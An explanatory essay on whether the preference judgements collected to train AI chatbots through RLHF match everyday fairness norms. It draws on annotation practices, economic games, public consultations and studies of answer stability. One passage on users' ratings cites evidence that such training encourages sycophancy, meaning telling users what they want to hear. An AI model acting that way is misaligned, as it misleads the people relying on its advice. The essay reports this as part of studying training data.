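# Whether the fairness judgements collected to train AI match everyday fairness

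## The inference from a collected answer to a fairness norm

Companies train AI chatbots partly on preference data, which are records of how paid annotators compared or rated a system's answers. Some of the comparisons concern fairness, such as how a group should share money or who should get the larger room. A chatbot that learns from them will advise people who never took part, so it matters whether the annotators' answers match a fairness norm, a shared rule about fair treatment that people expect one another to follow.

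Suppose a manager asks how to divide a $10,000 bonus among a team of four, one of whom did about half the work. Answer A recommends $2,500 each. Answer B recommends $5,000 for that person and an even split of the rest among the other three. An annotator, Maria, sees the question and both answers. Her instructions are to choose the better answer, and she clicks A.

### From a click to a habit

Her click records the manager's question, the answer she chose and the one she didn't. It doesn't record her reason or how strongly she held her view. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the second omission as the weakness of pairwise comparison, which is otherwise a simple format.

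The same textbook describes the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Developers start with a model that can already produce text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then have it write several answers to each question, collect people's comparisons of them, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to an earlier copy of itself.

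A reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that links these numbers to clicks:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts about 73%. Training finds the scores that make the annotators' clicks most likely. If three annotators in four chose A, and the reward model were fitted only to this pair, the gap between the scores would be about 1.1 points. The gap would be the same if the three barely cared and the fourth was outraged, because the calculation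 uses only the share of clicks.

Developers fit the reward model to many comparisons at once, and it also has to score answers that no annotator ever saw. If answers that recommend equal shares tend to win, the reward model may come to give equal shares higher scores in general. In the last stage, the chatbot then learns to recommend them, possibly for rent or an inheritance as well as for bonuses. Developers repeat the cycle with fresh data, so this tendency can shift over time. Some developers skip the reward model and train the system directly on the choices, using direct preference optimisation, which Kuwata et al. (2026) apply to handwriting in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*. With either method, Maria's click pushes the system towards answer A.

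*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure in statistical terms as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy preferences that may differ between people. On that description, the click is a partial observation of something that exists separately from it, but the record does not show what that something is.

### Four readings of the click

Maria may prefer answer A because it is shorter and warmer than B, qualities she would like whatever the subject. Or she may be making a fairness judgement, that equal shares are fair. She may instead be reporting what she believes other people think is fair, which makes sense if she wants to give the answer her employer expects. Or her click may reflect how she would act if she were dividing the bonus herself and could keep part of it.

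A person's taste in wording, fairness judgement, belief about what others consider fair, and past conduct can all differ. Suppose Maria likes the wording of answer A, which recommends equal shares. She judges that whoever did half the work should get half the money, as answer B recommends, but she believes that most people would call equal shares fair. Last year, when she led a team of four and had $10,000 to divide, she kept $4,000 and gave the other three $2,000 each, which neither answer recommends. She clicks on A, which matches her taste and her belief about other people. A developer who takes that click for her own fairness judgement would wrongly conclude that she thinks equal shares are fair.

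### Two games with ten dollars

Much of the experimental evidence on how people act when fairness costs them money comes from a few simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Suppose the proposer offers $3 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the responder gets $3 and the proposer keeps $7; if not, both get nothing.

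A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. People do not play that way. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that the most common offer is half and that offers average 40 to 50% of the sum. Acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero once offers drop below 20%. (Güth ran the first of these experiments, which he published with two of his students in 1982.)

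Researchers treat a rejection as a fairness judgement that the responder pays to make. A responder who refuses $3 gives up that money to deny the proposer $7. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) gives the usual interpretation, that the responder is punishing an unfair offer, perhaps from a dislike of unequal outcomes. The proposer's motive is harder to infer, because an offer of $5 may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection. Güth and Kocher note that, given how responders actually behave, offering 40 or 50% also earns a proposer the most.

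In the dictator game, one player decides how to split the money and the other has no say, so the first player need not fear rejection. For example, a player with $10 might give $2 and keep $8. Levitt and List report that more than 60% of players typically give something, with a mean gift of roughly 20% of the money. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled evidence from more than a hundred experiments and found a higher average, about 28%. Researchers interpret the gifts as altruism or as a preference for fair outcomes. A $2 gift alone doesn't show which motive the player had, since a player may give it out of kindness while thinking that the other player had no claim to anything.

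Researchers use the two games to study fairness because players give up money to act on it, and the amount can be measured. Maria gave up nothing when she clicked. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, count the ultimatum game among the gold-standard tasks for studying how people weigh fairness in decisions. It has a clear measure, the money a responder will forgo, whereas in many real settings people do not even agree on a definition of fairness.

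However, a game records conduct, which can differ from the rule a player recognises. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) explore the idea that players bring social norms with them into the laboratory and differ in how sensitive they are to them. If so, two dictators can know the same rule, yet one will give $5 and the other nothing. Researchers can also ask about the rule directly. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) paid people if their rating of how appropriate an action is matched the rating others gave. This procedure targets people's beliefs about others' ratings rather than their own verdicts. The study included dictators, recipients and third parties with no stake in the money, and found that the norms people reported for dictator-game giving did not depend on their role.

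### Two kinds of validity, two senses of preference

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what its users claim it measures. Psychologists separate the construct (here, Maria's fairness judgement) from the indicator (her click). In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The word "better" in Maria's instruction is at least as open to interpretation. Asking her again would not expose the problem, because an annotator who always takes "better" to mean "more kindly worded" will give the same answer every time.

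In the standard ultimatum game the $10 is a windfall, and players may split it evenly mainly because neither of them earned it. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid for the two roles at auction. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, even splits almost disappeared, and responders received about a third of the sum. A team bonus looks more like the auctioned version than the windfall, since the team has worked for it. A preference for even splits in the standard game may therefore not show how people think a bonus should be divided.

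External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Levitt and List call it generalizability and treat it as an assumption that experimenters make whenever they extend a laboratory finding to the outside world. Even if Maria's click captures her fairness judgement, and so has construct validity, that judgement might hold only for strangers' money on a screen and change when her own colleagues are waiting for their shares.

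A stated preference is what people say they prefer, and a revealed preference is what their choices imply they prefer. Economists tend to use "preferences" in the second sense, to mean the choices people make, particularly the tradeoffs between things they value (Camerer and Fehr, 2004, *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games*). Annotation doesn't fit neatly into either category. Maria did make a choice, but it changed nobody's bonus and she gave up nothing to make it. Her click is closer to saying how other people should divide money than to dividing it herself.

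Costly choices do not directly show what people judge to be fair either. Levitt and List model the satisfaction a person gets from an action as a sum, U = M + W. W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit, which depends on social norms and how closely others are watching, among other things. An observer sees only the action, which depends on the total. A dictator who keeps $8 may think an $8–$2 split is fair, or he may think only an even split is fair but want the extra $3 more than he minds being unfair.

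### The premises

It takes several premises to conclude from clicks like Maria's that equal shares are the fairness norm for bonuses and that a chatbot does well to recommend them. Ghafouri and colleagues find that the usual training procedure assumes that each person has a preference about the answers, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. A claim about everyday fairness needs more than these assumptions because it also concerns what people do. The full inference, with the bonus as the example, is as follows.

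1. **The person holds a judgement.** Maria has a view on equal shares versus shares by contribution, and she would have the same view next week.
2. **The question does not alter it.** She would give the same verdict if the instruction asked which answer was fairer, or if B stood on the left of the screen and A on the right.
3. **Knowing the purpose does not alter it.** Maria knows that a company will train an AI system on her choice, and she answers as she would if she did not know.
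4. **Pooling preserves it.** Once the developer combines her answer with everyone else's, the resulting score reflects what the group judges fair.
5. **It agrees with conduct.** People who choose equal shares on the screen also divide money equally when they have some to divide, including when this leaves less for them.
6. **Agreement with conduct is what we should want.** If answers and behaviour came apart, that would count against the answers as training data.

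Each premise can fail separately. Maria may have held a firm view for years but click against it because the word "better" made her think about tone. She may also give the same verdict under every wording but become stricter once she learns that an AI system will copy her. Treiman and colleagues designed their ultimatum-game experiments to test this possibility. Pooling can mislead even if every annotator faithfully reports a settled judgement. If 55% of annotators favour equal shares and 45% favour shares by contribution, equal shares get the higher score, although the group has no shared rule. A whole office can also sincerely agree that equal shares are fair while its managers keep dividing bonuses another way.

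The premise about what we should want is a value judgement, while the others are factual claims that experiments can support or undermine. Ghafouri and colleagues say the signs of a genuine preference include predicting actual choices and staying stable over time and across wordings, so for them a mismatch between an answer and conduct is a reason to doubt the answer. Someone who wants a chatbot to advise managers by the standards they profess, including those they fail to meet, could accept the same mismatch without faulting the data.

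## Where fairness judgements for AI training come from

Maria is only one kind of judge. Developers and researchers also recruit panels from many countries, consult the public on written rules, collect verdicts from internet forums, record what users like and have AI models judge. Few of their questions are about fairness, so a developer who wants to know what people think is fair usually has to infer it from answers to other questions.

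### Paid comparisons of chatbot answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. About 80% of the questions used to train the reward model were ones customers had typed into a test page for OpenAI's models, and the contractors wrote the rest. For each question, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, but the training formula averages over them, so a long ranking counts no more than a short one.

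OpenAI chose these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the company looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers' labels. If the contractors later shared the researchers' view of what is fair, that would be weak evidence that the view is common. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

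OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases when ranking them for the final evaluation. In borderline evaluation cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. In the bonus example, the user is the manager, and his team is not part of the conversation. A contractor following the training instruction may therefore prefer an answer that helps the manager avoid an argument, regardless of what she thinks the team deserves.

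Few of these prompts are directly about right and wrong. Contractors checked some of the reward model's training prompts for this and marked 1.1% as requesting a moral judgement, which would be about 365 prompts if the share held for all 33,000. Fairness can also come up in requests for advice, such as the manager's question, and these made up 3.9% of the prompts in the test set. But the closest thing to a fairness label on the contractors' form was a box for answers that denigrate a protected class, which would not cover an answer that cheats one member of the team out of her share.

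For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited annotators on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The annotators wrote their own messages to a chatbot and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

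The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, with some guidance, such as that the chatbot should help as a friend or an expert would. They selected people for the quality and variety of their conversations, guessing that good writers would be good judges, and did not filter them by how they voted. Early on, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the annotators', they agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

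Free interpretation has the advantage that nobody told the annotators what to think, but it creates the same ambiguity as in Maria's instruction to choose the "better" answer. A reply can be harmful because it is racist or because it explains how to rob a bank, and the record is the same either way. The annotators could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

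A model trained this way may not take a position on fairness. In one sample conversation that Bai and colleagues print, a user asks whether to side with their mother over their girlfriend. The trained model replies that it can't advise on taking sides and that the user should follow their own conscience. Annotators may well like that reply, but it doesn't show which side they would have thought was right.

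Anthropic says it tried to pay all its annotators significantly more than California's minimum wage. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fee per task, which gave them a reason to hurry, while Upwork workers could earn by the hour. Among the 30 or so regular annotators, those from Mechanical Turk supplied 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. Overall, the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a satisfaction survey considered their pay fair. Pay gave all these people a reason to do the job well enough to keep it, but no stake in whether the advice was fair.

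### A panel of 1,500 people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much the choice of annotators matters. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In Britain and the United States, they matched the samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 smaller national studies so that each region of the world would have a similar number of people. They paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

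Each participant first filled in a survey covering age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, and familiarity with chatbots. Participants could decline to answer the demographic questions. They also described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI system should behave, and rated how important various qualities of an answer were to them. An anonymous identifier links every later rating to this profile, so researchers can check whether, for example, older participants rate an answer differently, which they couldn't do with Maria's click alone.

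Participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. The manager with the $10,000 could have raised his problem in a conversation about something important to him. He would have seen up to four replies from different AI models, which the researchers had told to stay within 50 words. He would have rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software would have recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to him. The model he scored highest would have continued the conversation. At the end, he would have rated the reasons for his choice and written a comment on the whole exchange.

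The slider records strength of feeling, so it distinguishes a participant who scores two replies 95 and 10 from one who scores them 55 and 50. Kirk and colleagues concede that these scores are harder to compare between people, because one person's 80 may be another's 60. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, which removes the pressure to apply a company's rules but leaves participants free to score for style. For instance, refusals lowered scores and longer replies raised them, although the style features the researchers tested explained only 6% of the variation.

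Kirk and colleagues call the scores "contextual preferences" and avoid the economists' term "revealed preferences", which fits neither the scores nor Maria's click well. Even within the study, the priorities people stated in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for particular choices. The researchers suggest that the topics, the models or the task design may partly explain this. Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistent ratings in PRISM.

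Survey participants did not rate the importance of fairness. The closest quality they rated was probably how well an answer reflects their values, which averaged 54 out of 100, compared with 86 to 89 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness. Participants could still raise fairness unprompted when they wrote instructions for an AI system. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read and coded all 1,500 of these texts in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found that 12% included a request for equality or social justice, the category that covers fairness, and 49% included a request for truthfulness.

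These people's idea of fairness was narrower than the everyday one. Many asked the AI to include people of different cultures or not to discriminate, often naming sexism or racism. A few wanted it to actively promote equality. None of the 1,500 answers fell under the researchers' category for returning favours, although returning them is a large part of fairness among friends and colleagues.

People may still care about reciprocity. The instructions averaged 40 words, and participants wrote down whatever came to mind first. They were also asked how an AI system should behave, which is more likely to make them worry about prejudice and made-up facts than think about sharing a bill. The coding also depends on judgement. Two people who coded the same sample reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

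PRISM is much better than a group of 40 contractors for finding out who holds which view. Its participants are still English speakers who do online studies for money, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. It is much better evidence of what these people want from a chatbot than of what they consider fair.

### Public input on written rules

Some developers ask the public what rules an AI system should follow, instead of collecting reactions to its answers. In 2023 Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the American public proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards public participation in this kind of training, and they criticise the exercise for including only US citizens.

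A vote on a principle addresses fairness more directly than a choice between two replies, but people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Someone who wants equal bonuses can vote for the principle that an AI should treat people fairly, and so can someone who wants the person who did half the work to get half the money. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found the same difficulty with truthfulness, which some people took to mean citing experts and others took to mean voicing unpopular views.

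OpenAI's consultation, by contrast, used concrete cases to test the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation of about the same size. The consultation's participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between five and 20 invented questions, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

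The company then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average, and OpenAI names fairness among the areas of high agreement. This doesn't establish that the public shares OpenAI's idea of fairness, because OpenAI wrote the questions and generated the answers, and participants could only choose among those answers. The model had also been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

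Participants judged each case in isolation and did not have to weigh one principle against another. Everyday fairness often requires this, for example when equal bonuses would avoid conflict but give the hardest worker less than they deserve.

The participants' rankings can influence the trained model, but only after OpenAI has decided how to use them. Researchers and AI models looked for patterns in the rankings and turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training, among other uses. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The team did not check the final wording with the participants.

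*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same consultation that records people's reasons. After ranking the answers, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. The researchers based the questions on 12 sections of the Spec, including "Uphold fairness". After cleaning, the dataset had 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria.

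One of the questions comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to know how he can legally avoid hiring them. Participants wanted the answer to warn him about the law, avoid repeating the stereotype, state a clear moral objection and keep a neutral tone, though the last two are in some tension. Hitzig and colleagues then produced a shorter version of the dataset with at most four highly rated and compatible criteria per question. For this question they kept the legal warning, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and a ban on encouraging men-only advertisements. They left out the moral objection, perhaps because it clashed with the neutral tone, so an answer could meet all four criteria without saying that the manager's plan is unfair.

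The longer version keeps the conflicts, and a formula combines them into a score. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 10 points (5 × 2). A criterion that one person adds and rates 10 also contributes 10 points (10 × 1), although nobody else has seen it.

When Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also disagreed with one another, which limits how accurately any single score could predict their preferences.

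OpenAI has disclosed much about this consultation, including the countries, the task and the data, but the main text of its announcement does not give a rate of pay. The people it consulted are not the annotators whose comparisons train its reward models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that AI companies offer little transparency about that wider annotation process. The detailed accounts of instructions and pay at OpenAI and Anthropic described above date from 2022 and may not match either company's current practice.

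### Real disputes and real users

On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, people describe a quarrel from their own lives and ask who was in the wrong. For example, the person who did half the work might post there if the manager split the bonus equally. Readers answer with one of a few standard verdicts, which blame the poster, the other party, both or neither. Researchers have turned these posts into datasets of moral judgement, and these quarrels are closer to everyday fairness than the cases contractors see.

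The forum's readers would hear only her side. They'd judge the people as well as the division, so a reader might think equal shares were fair and still blame the manager for announcing them rudely. They wouldn't have to work with anyone involved the next morning. People post about quarrels, so the forum contains few of the many small divisions that everyone accepts without comment.

Other data from Reddit have less to do with fairness. Kirk and colleagues note that human feedback is expensive, which encourages developers to take preferences from existing websites. One such dataset uses upvotes to measure which answer readers prefer. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for an AI judge that predicts those upvotes. The judge must bear in mind that people often upvote an answer because it is helpful, relevant, interesting or entertaining.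 A funny answer could therefore easily get more upvotes than a careful account of who deserves what.

Chatbot users also supply ratings. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Kirk and colleagues note that Arena and similar collections draw on narrow communities and consist largely of coding and other practical tasks. When they ranked AI models by the same method on Arena's data and on PRISM's, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse on PRISM's. The topics, the people or their incentives could explain the difference. A developer would have reached different conclusions about which answers people prefer depending on which source they used.

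Unlike a contractor, a real user has to live with the advice, so his rating is more serious, but on questions of fairness it can also be more biased. If the manager will share in the bonus, he may prefer the answer that leaves him the most, and the colleagues who lose by it don't get to rate it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite evidence that training on human feedback encourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A log of the conversation is also incomplete, since it may show that the manager thanked the chatbot for recommending equal shares but not how he divided the money.

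### AI models as judges

Developers can also leave the comparison to an AI model. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model chooses between answers using a short list of written principles. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the list draws on the UN's declaration of human rights and on the work of AI laboratories. Under one principle, the model must choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. The model therefore has to predict how other people would react, much as someone might guess what most colleagues would think of equal bonuses, and no one in that audience checks the prediction.

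The wording of such instructions determines how much fairness enters into the judgement. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the judge is asked whether a response is harmful, considering whether it is offensive or discriminatory, helps with something dangerous or illegal, or gives sensitive advice without modesty or care. The judge gives a single yes or no covering all of these. It may therefore call a response harmful for reasons unrelated to discrimination, and it probably wouldn't call a polite, legal recommendation to underpay the hardest worker harmful.

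AI judges are cheap and can apply the same rule millions of times, so a developer could write a precise question about fairness and have a judge answer it for far more cases than any human panel could. The answers would not be new evidence about what people think, because the judge learned what words such as "fair" mean from human text and often from human ratings, as OpenAI acknowledges of the model that applied its Spec. Any mistake in those ratings can pass into the judge's verdicts, and then into the next model trained on them.

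Almost none of the people in these sources divide something they could have kept. The main exceptions are in experiments such as Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum games, where the players' choices train an AI system. In the table below, an affected party is someone who gains or loses by the decision, and a bystander is someone who does neither.

| Source | Role of the person asked | What they have at stake | Nearness to an everyday decision |
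|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons of chatbot answers | Bystander; at Anthropic, also plays the user | Pay and further work | Far: compares replies, few of which concern fairness |
| PRISM | User for the length of a study | £9 an hour, whatever the ratings | Middling: own topic, but only rates the reply |
| Votes on principles (Collective Constitutional AI) | Bystander, possibly a future user | Little beyond an interest in how AI behaves | Far: general rules without a case |
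| OpenAI's consultation and CoVal | Bystander to an invented user's problem | Nothing in the case itself | Middling: concrete cases, but invented ones |
| "Am I the Asshole" verdicts | Bystander; the poster is an affected party | Nothing for readers | Near: a real dispute, told by one side |
| Users' ratings and logs | User, sometimes an affected party | Has to live with the advice | Near if the user has a real decision to make; far for coding |
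| AI judges with written principles | No person answers | None | Far: a model applies a rule |

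## Whether people hold a stable judgement to report

Maria has to choose answer A or B even if she has never thought about how to divide a bonus. The first premise is that she has a judgement to report and would make the same one next week. Researchers can test this by asking people the same question more than once.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds, according to what lies behind them.

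A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. Suppose Maria must choose the fairer of two formulas for dividing a heating bill among the firms in an office building. She has no view, but she can't continue without choosing one, so she picks the first.

A **constructed preference** is formed while a person answers a question, from whatever the question brings to mind. Maria thinks that effort deserves a reward and also that teams should avoid resentment. If she has just spent a day covering for an idle colleague, she may think of effort first and divide the bonus according to work done. A week later she may think of resentment first and choose equal shares. Both answers reflect something she cares about, but she hadn't decided on either before she read the question.

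A **measurement artefact** comes from a fault in the task or in how someone carries it out. For example, Maria skims the two answers and clicks A because she thinks it gives the hardest worker more.

A **genuine preference** is one that Maria already holds. She favours equal shares this month and next, and she gives similar answers to similar questions. Her preference may still be weak, so that she leans towards equal shares without being sure.

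For the first kind, Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of American public opinion. On several political issues, people's answers were only weakly related to the ones they gave months later, as if many were choosing at random. Later survey researchers found that people answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also found that results change a lot when "I don't know" is an option, which it isn't in Maria's task.

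For the second kind, they cite a 1995 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people don't hold a complete ranking of their options. One sign is that people may choose one option over another but give the option they rejected a higher score.

People may also fail to notice when someone switches their answer, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect swapped preferences. If Maria clicked on A and later accepted B as her own choice, it would be hard to argue she had a firm judgement against B, though she might not have cared enough to check.

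### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for telling these kinds of answer apart:

- **Consistency over time:** Maria sees the same question again on another occasion.
- **Consistency across wordings:** she sees it again in different words.
- **Consistency across orders:** she sees the same two answers with their positions swapped.
- **Consistency across items:** she answers different questions about the same value, such as one about a bonus and one about shared rent.

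For the first three checks, the score is the share of repeated questions on which a participant's two answers match. With two options, guessing gives a score of about 50%. On a 100-point scale, answers within 15 points of each other can count as a match. The fourth check uses the correlation between a participant's answers to related questions. The researchers take low consistency over time as a sign of non-attitudes, and low consistency across wordings as a sign of constructed preferences.

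They had to use data that others had collected for other purposes, and they ran only the first two checks under those names. They tested consistency over time on PRISM, whose participants scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored replies to nearly identical messages. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%). That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in just over half of the 136 pairs the replies also differed, which is a good reason for different scores.

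The researchers then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They read each case and classified it:

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
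| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another, so the researchers call those scores a constructed preference.

The researchers acknowledge that they looked only at people who had been inconsistent, so these cases don't show how common each kind of answer is or how many people gave the same score twice. Their rule for classifying the cases also partly determined the result. They counted a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no plausible basis for a preference, as with a greeting. If Maria had guessed twice at the bonus question and given different answers, they would probably have recorded a constructed preference,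 because people have views about bonuses. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content.

For the second check, they used *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which annotators based in the United States rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar requests that 100 annotators had rated, and judged that in three of the pairs the requests differed only in wording. For these three pairs, annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

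In the remaining four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful than the other, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. In 8% of these comparisons, the annotator rated the supposedly milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, the researcher treated two requests about taking apart an app's code as equivalent, although only one includes an assurance that the weaknesses will not be exploited. An annotator who rated that request as less harmful may have been responding to the assurance rather than judging inconsistently.

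Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers would train on. For each annotator, they measured how much her ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by how much a random selection of her ratings would vary. A ratio near 1 means her ratings are no more alike within a theme than across unrelated requests. Most annotators scored below 1, so their ratings were at least somewhat more alike within a theme.

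The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The researchers also simulated a small annotation project by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking the majority verdict, counting any rating above 50 as harmful. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Removing half the annotators at random would be a useful comparison, since some labels would flip then too.

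According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the less consistent half shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the analysis that is the gap between the more and less consistent halves. The filtering would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or six to seven points.

It is also unclear whether the people removed are worse judges. Each theme contains both mild and serious requests, so an annotator who gives 90 to everything about privacy will look more consistent, and stricter, than one who gives 20 to a mild request and 90 to a serious one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

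None of these are fairness ratings. "Justice and fairness" is one of the themes in PluriHarms, but annotators rated how harmful a request was. Someone could think it unfair to give a colleague less than her share of a bonus and still give a request for help doing so a low harm score. But the results show that people can rate the same content very differently, which gives developers a reason to check whether the same happens with fairness questions.

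### Who should get the kidney

Two studies of kidney allocation are closer to fairness, because they concern who should get something that two people need. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants faced the same choices in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. On average, they changed their answers to controversial choices around 10 to 18% of the time. Each group had fewer than 50 people.

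*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a larger study, covering 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two patients. They saw eight facts about each one, including years on the waiting list, number of children, expected years of life gained, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

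Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the facts and swapped the patients' positions each time, so people would be less likely to recognise the repeated choices. In the two easiest choices, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

The researchers measured response instability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their usual answer. If Maria saw the same two patients ten times and chose the first patient eight times, her response instability would be 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six choices and was much lower for the two easiest.

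People's judgements were less stable when the choice was closer by their own standards and when they took more of the facts into account. Their judgements were also slightly less stable when they took longer to answer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the changes came only from rushing through the survey.

Dividing a bonus is more familiar than allocating a kidney, so people may have firmer views on it. They may also think less carefully about it, because less is at stake.

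### What a changed answer can mean

If 100 people answer Maria's bonus question on Monday and again on Friday, and 15 of them change their answer, the usual calculation puts the share of wrong answers below 15%.

Assume that everyone has a settled view and clicks against it by mistake with probability e, independently each time. A person's answers differ if the first is a mistake and the second is not, which has probability e(1 − e), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of a switch is therefore:

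P(switch) = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this equal to 0.15, the share of people who switch, gives an e of about 0.08. On this assumption, a single click matches the person's real view about 92% of the time.

The response instability in the larger kidney study corresponds to e in this formula, not to the rate of switching. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

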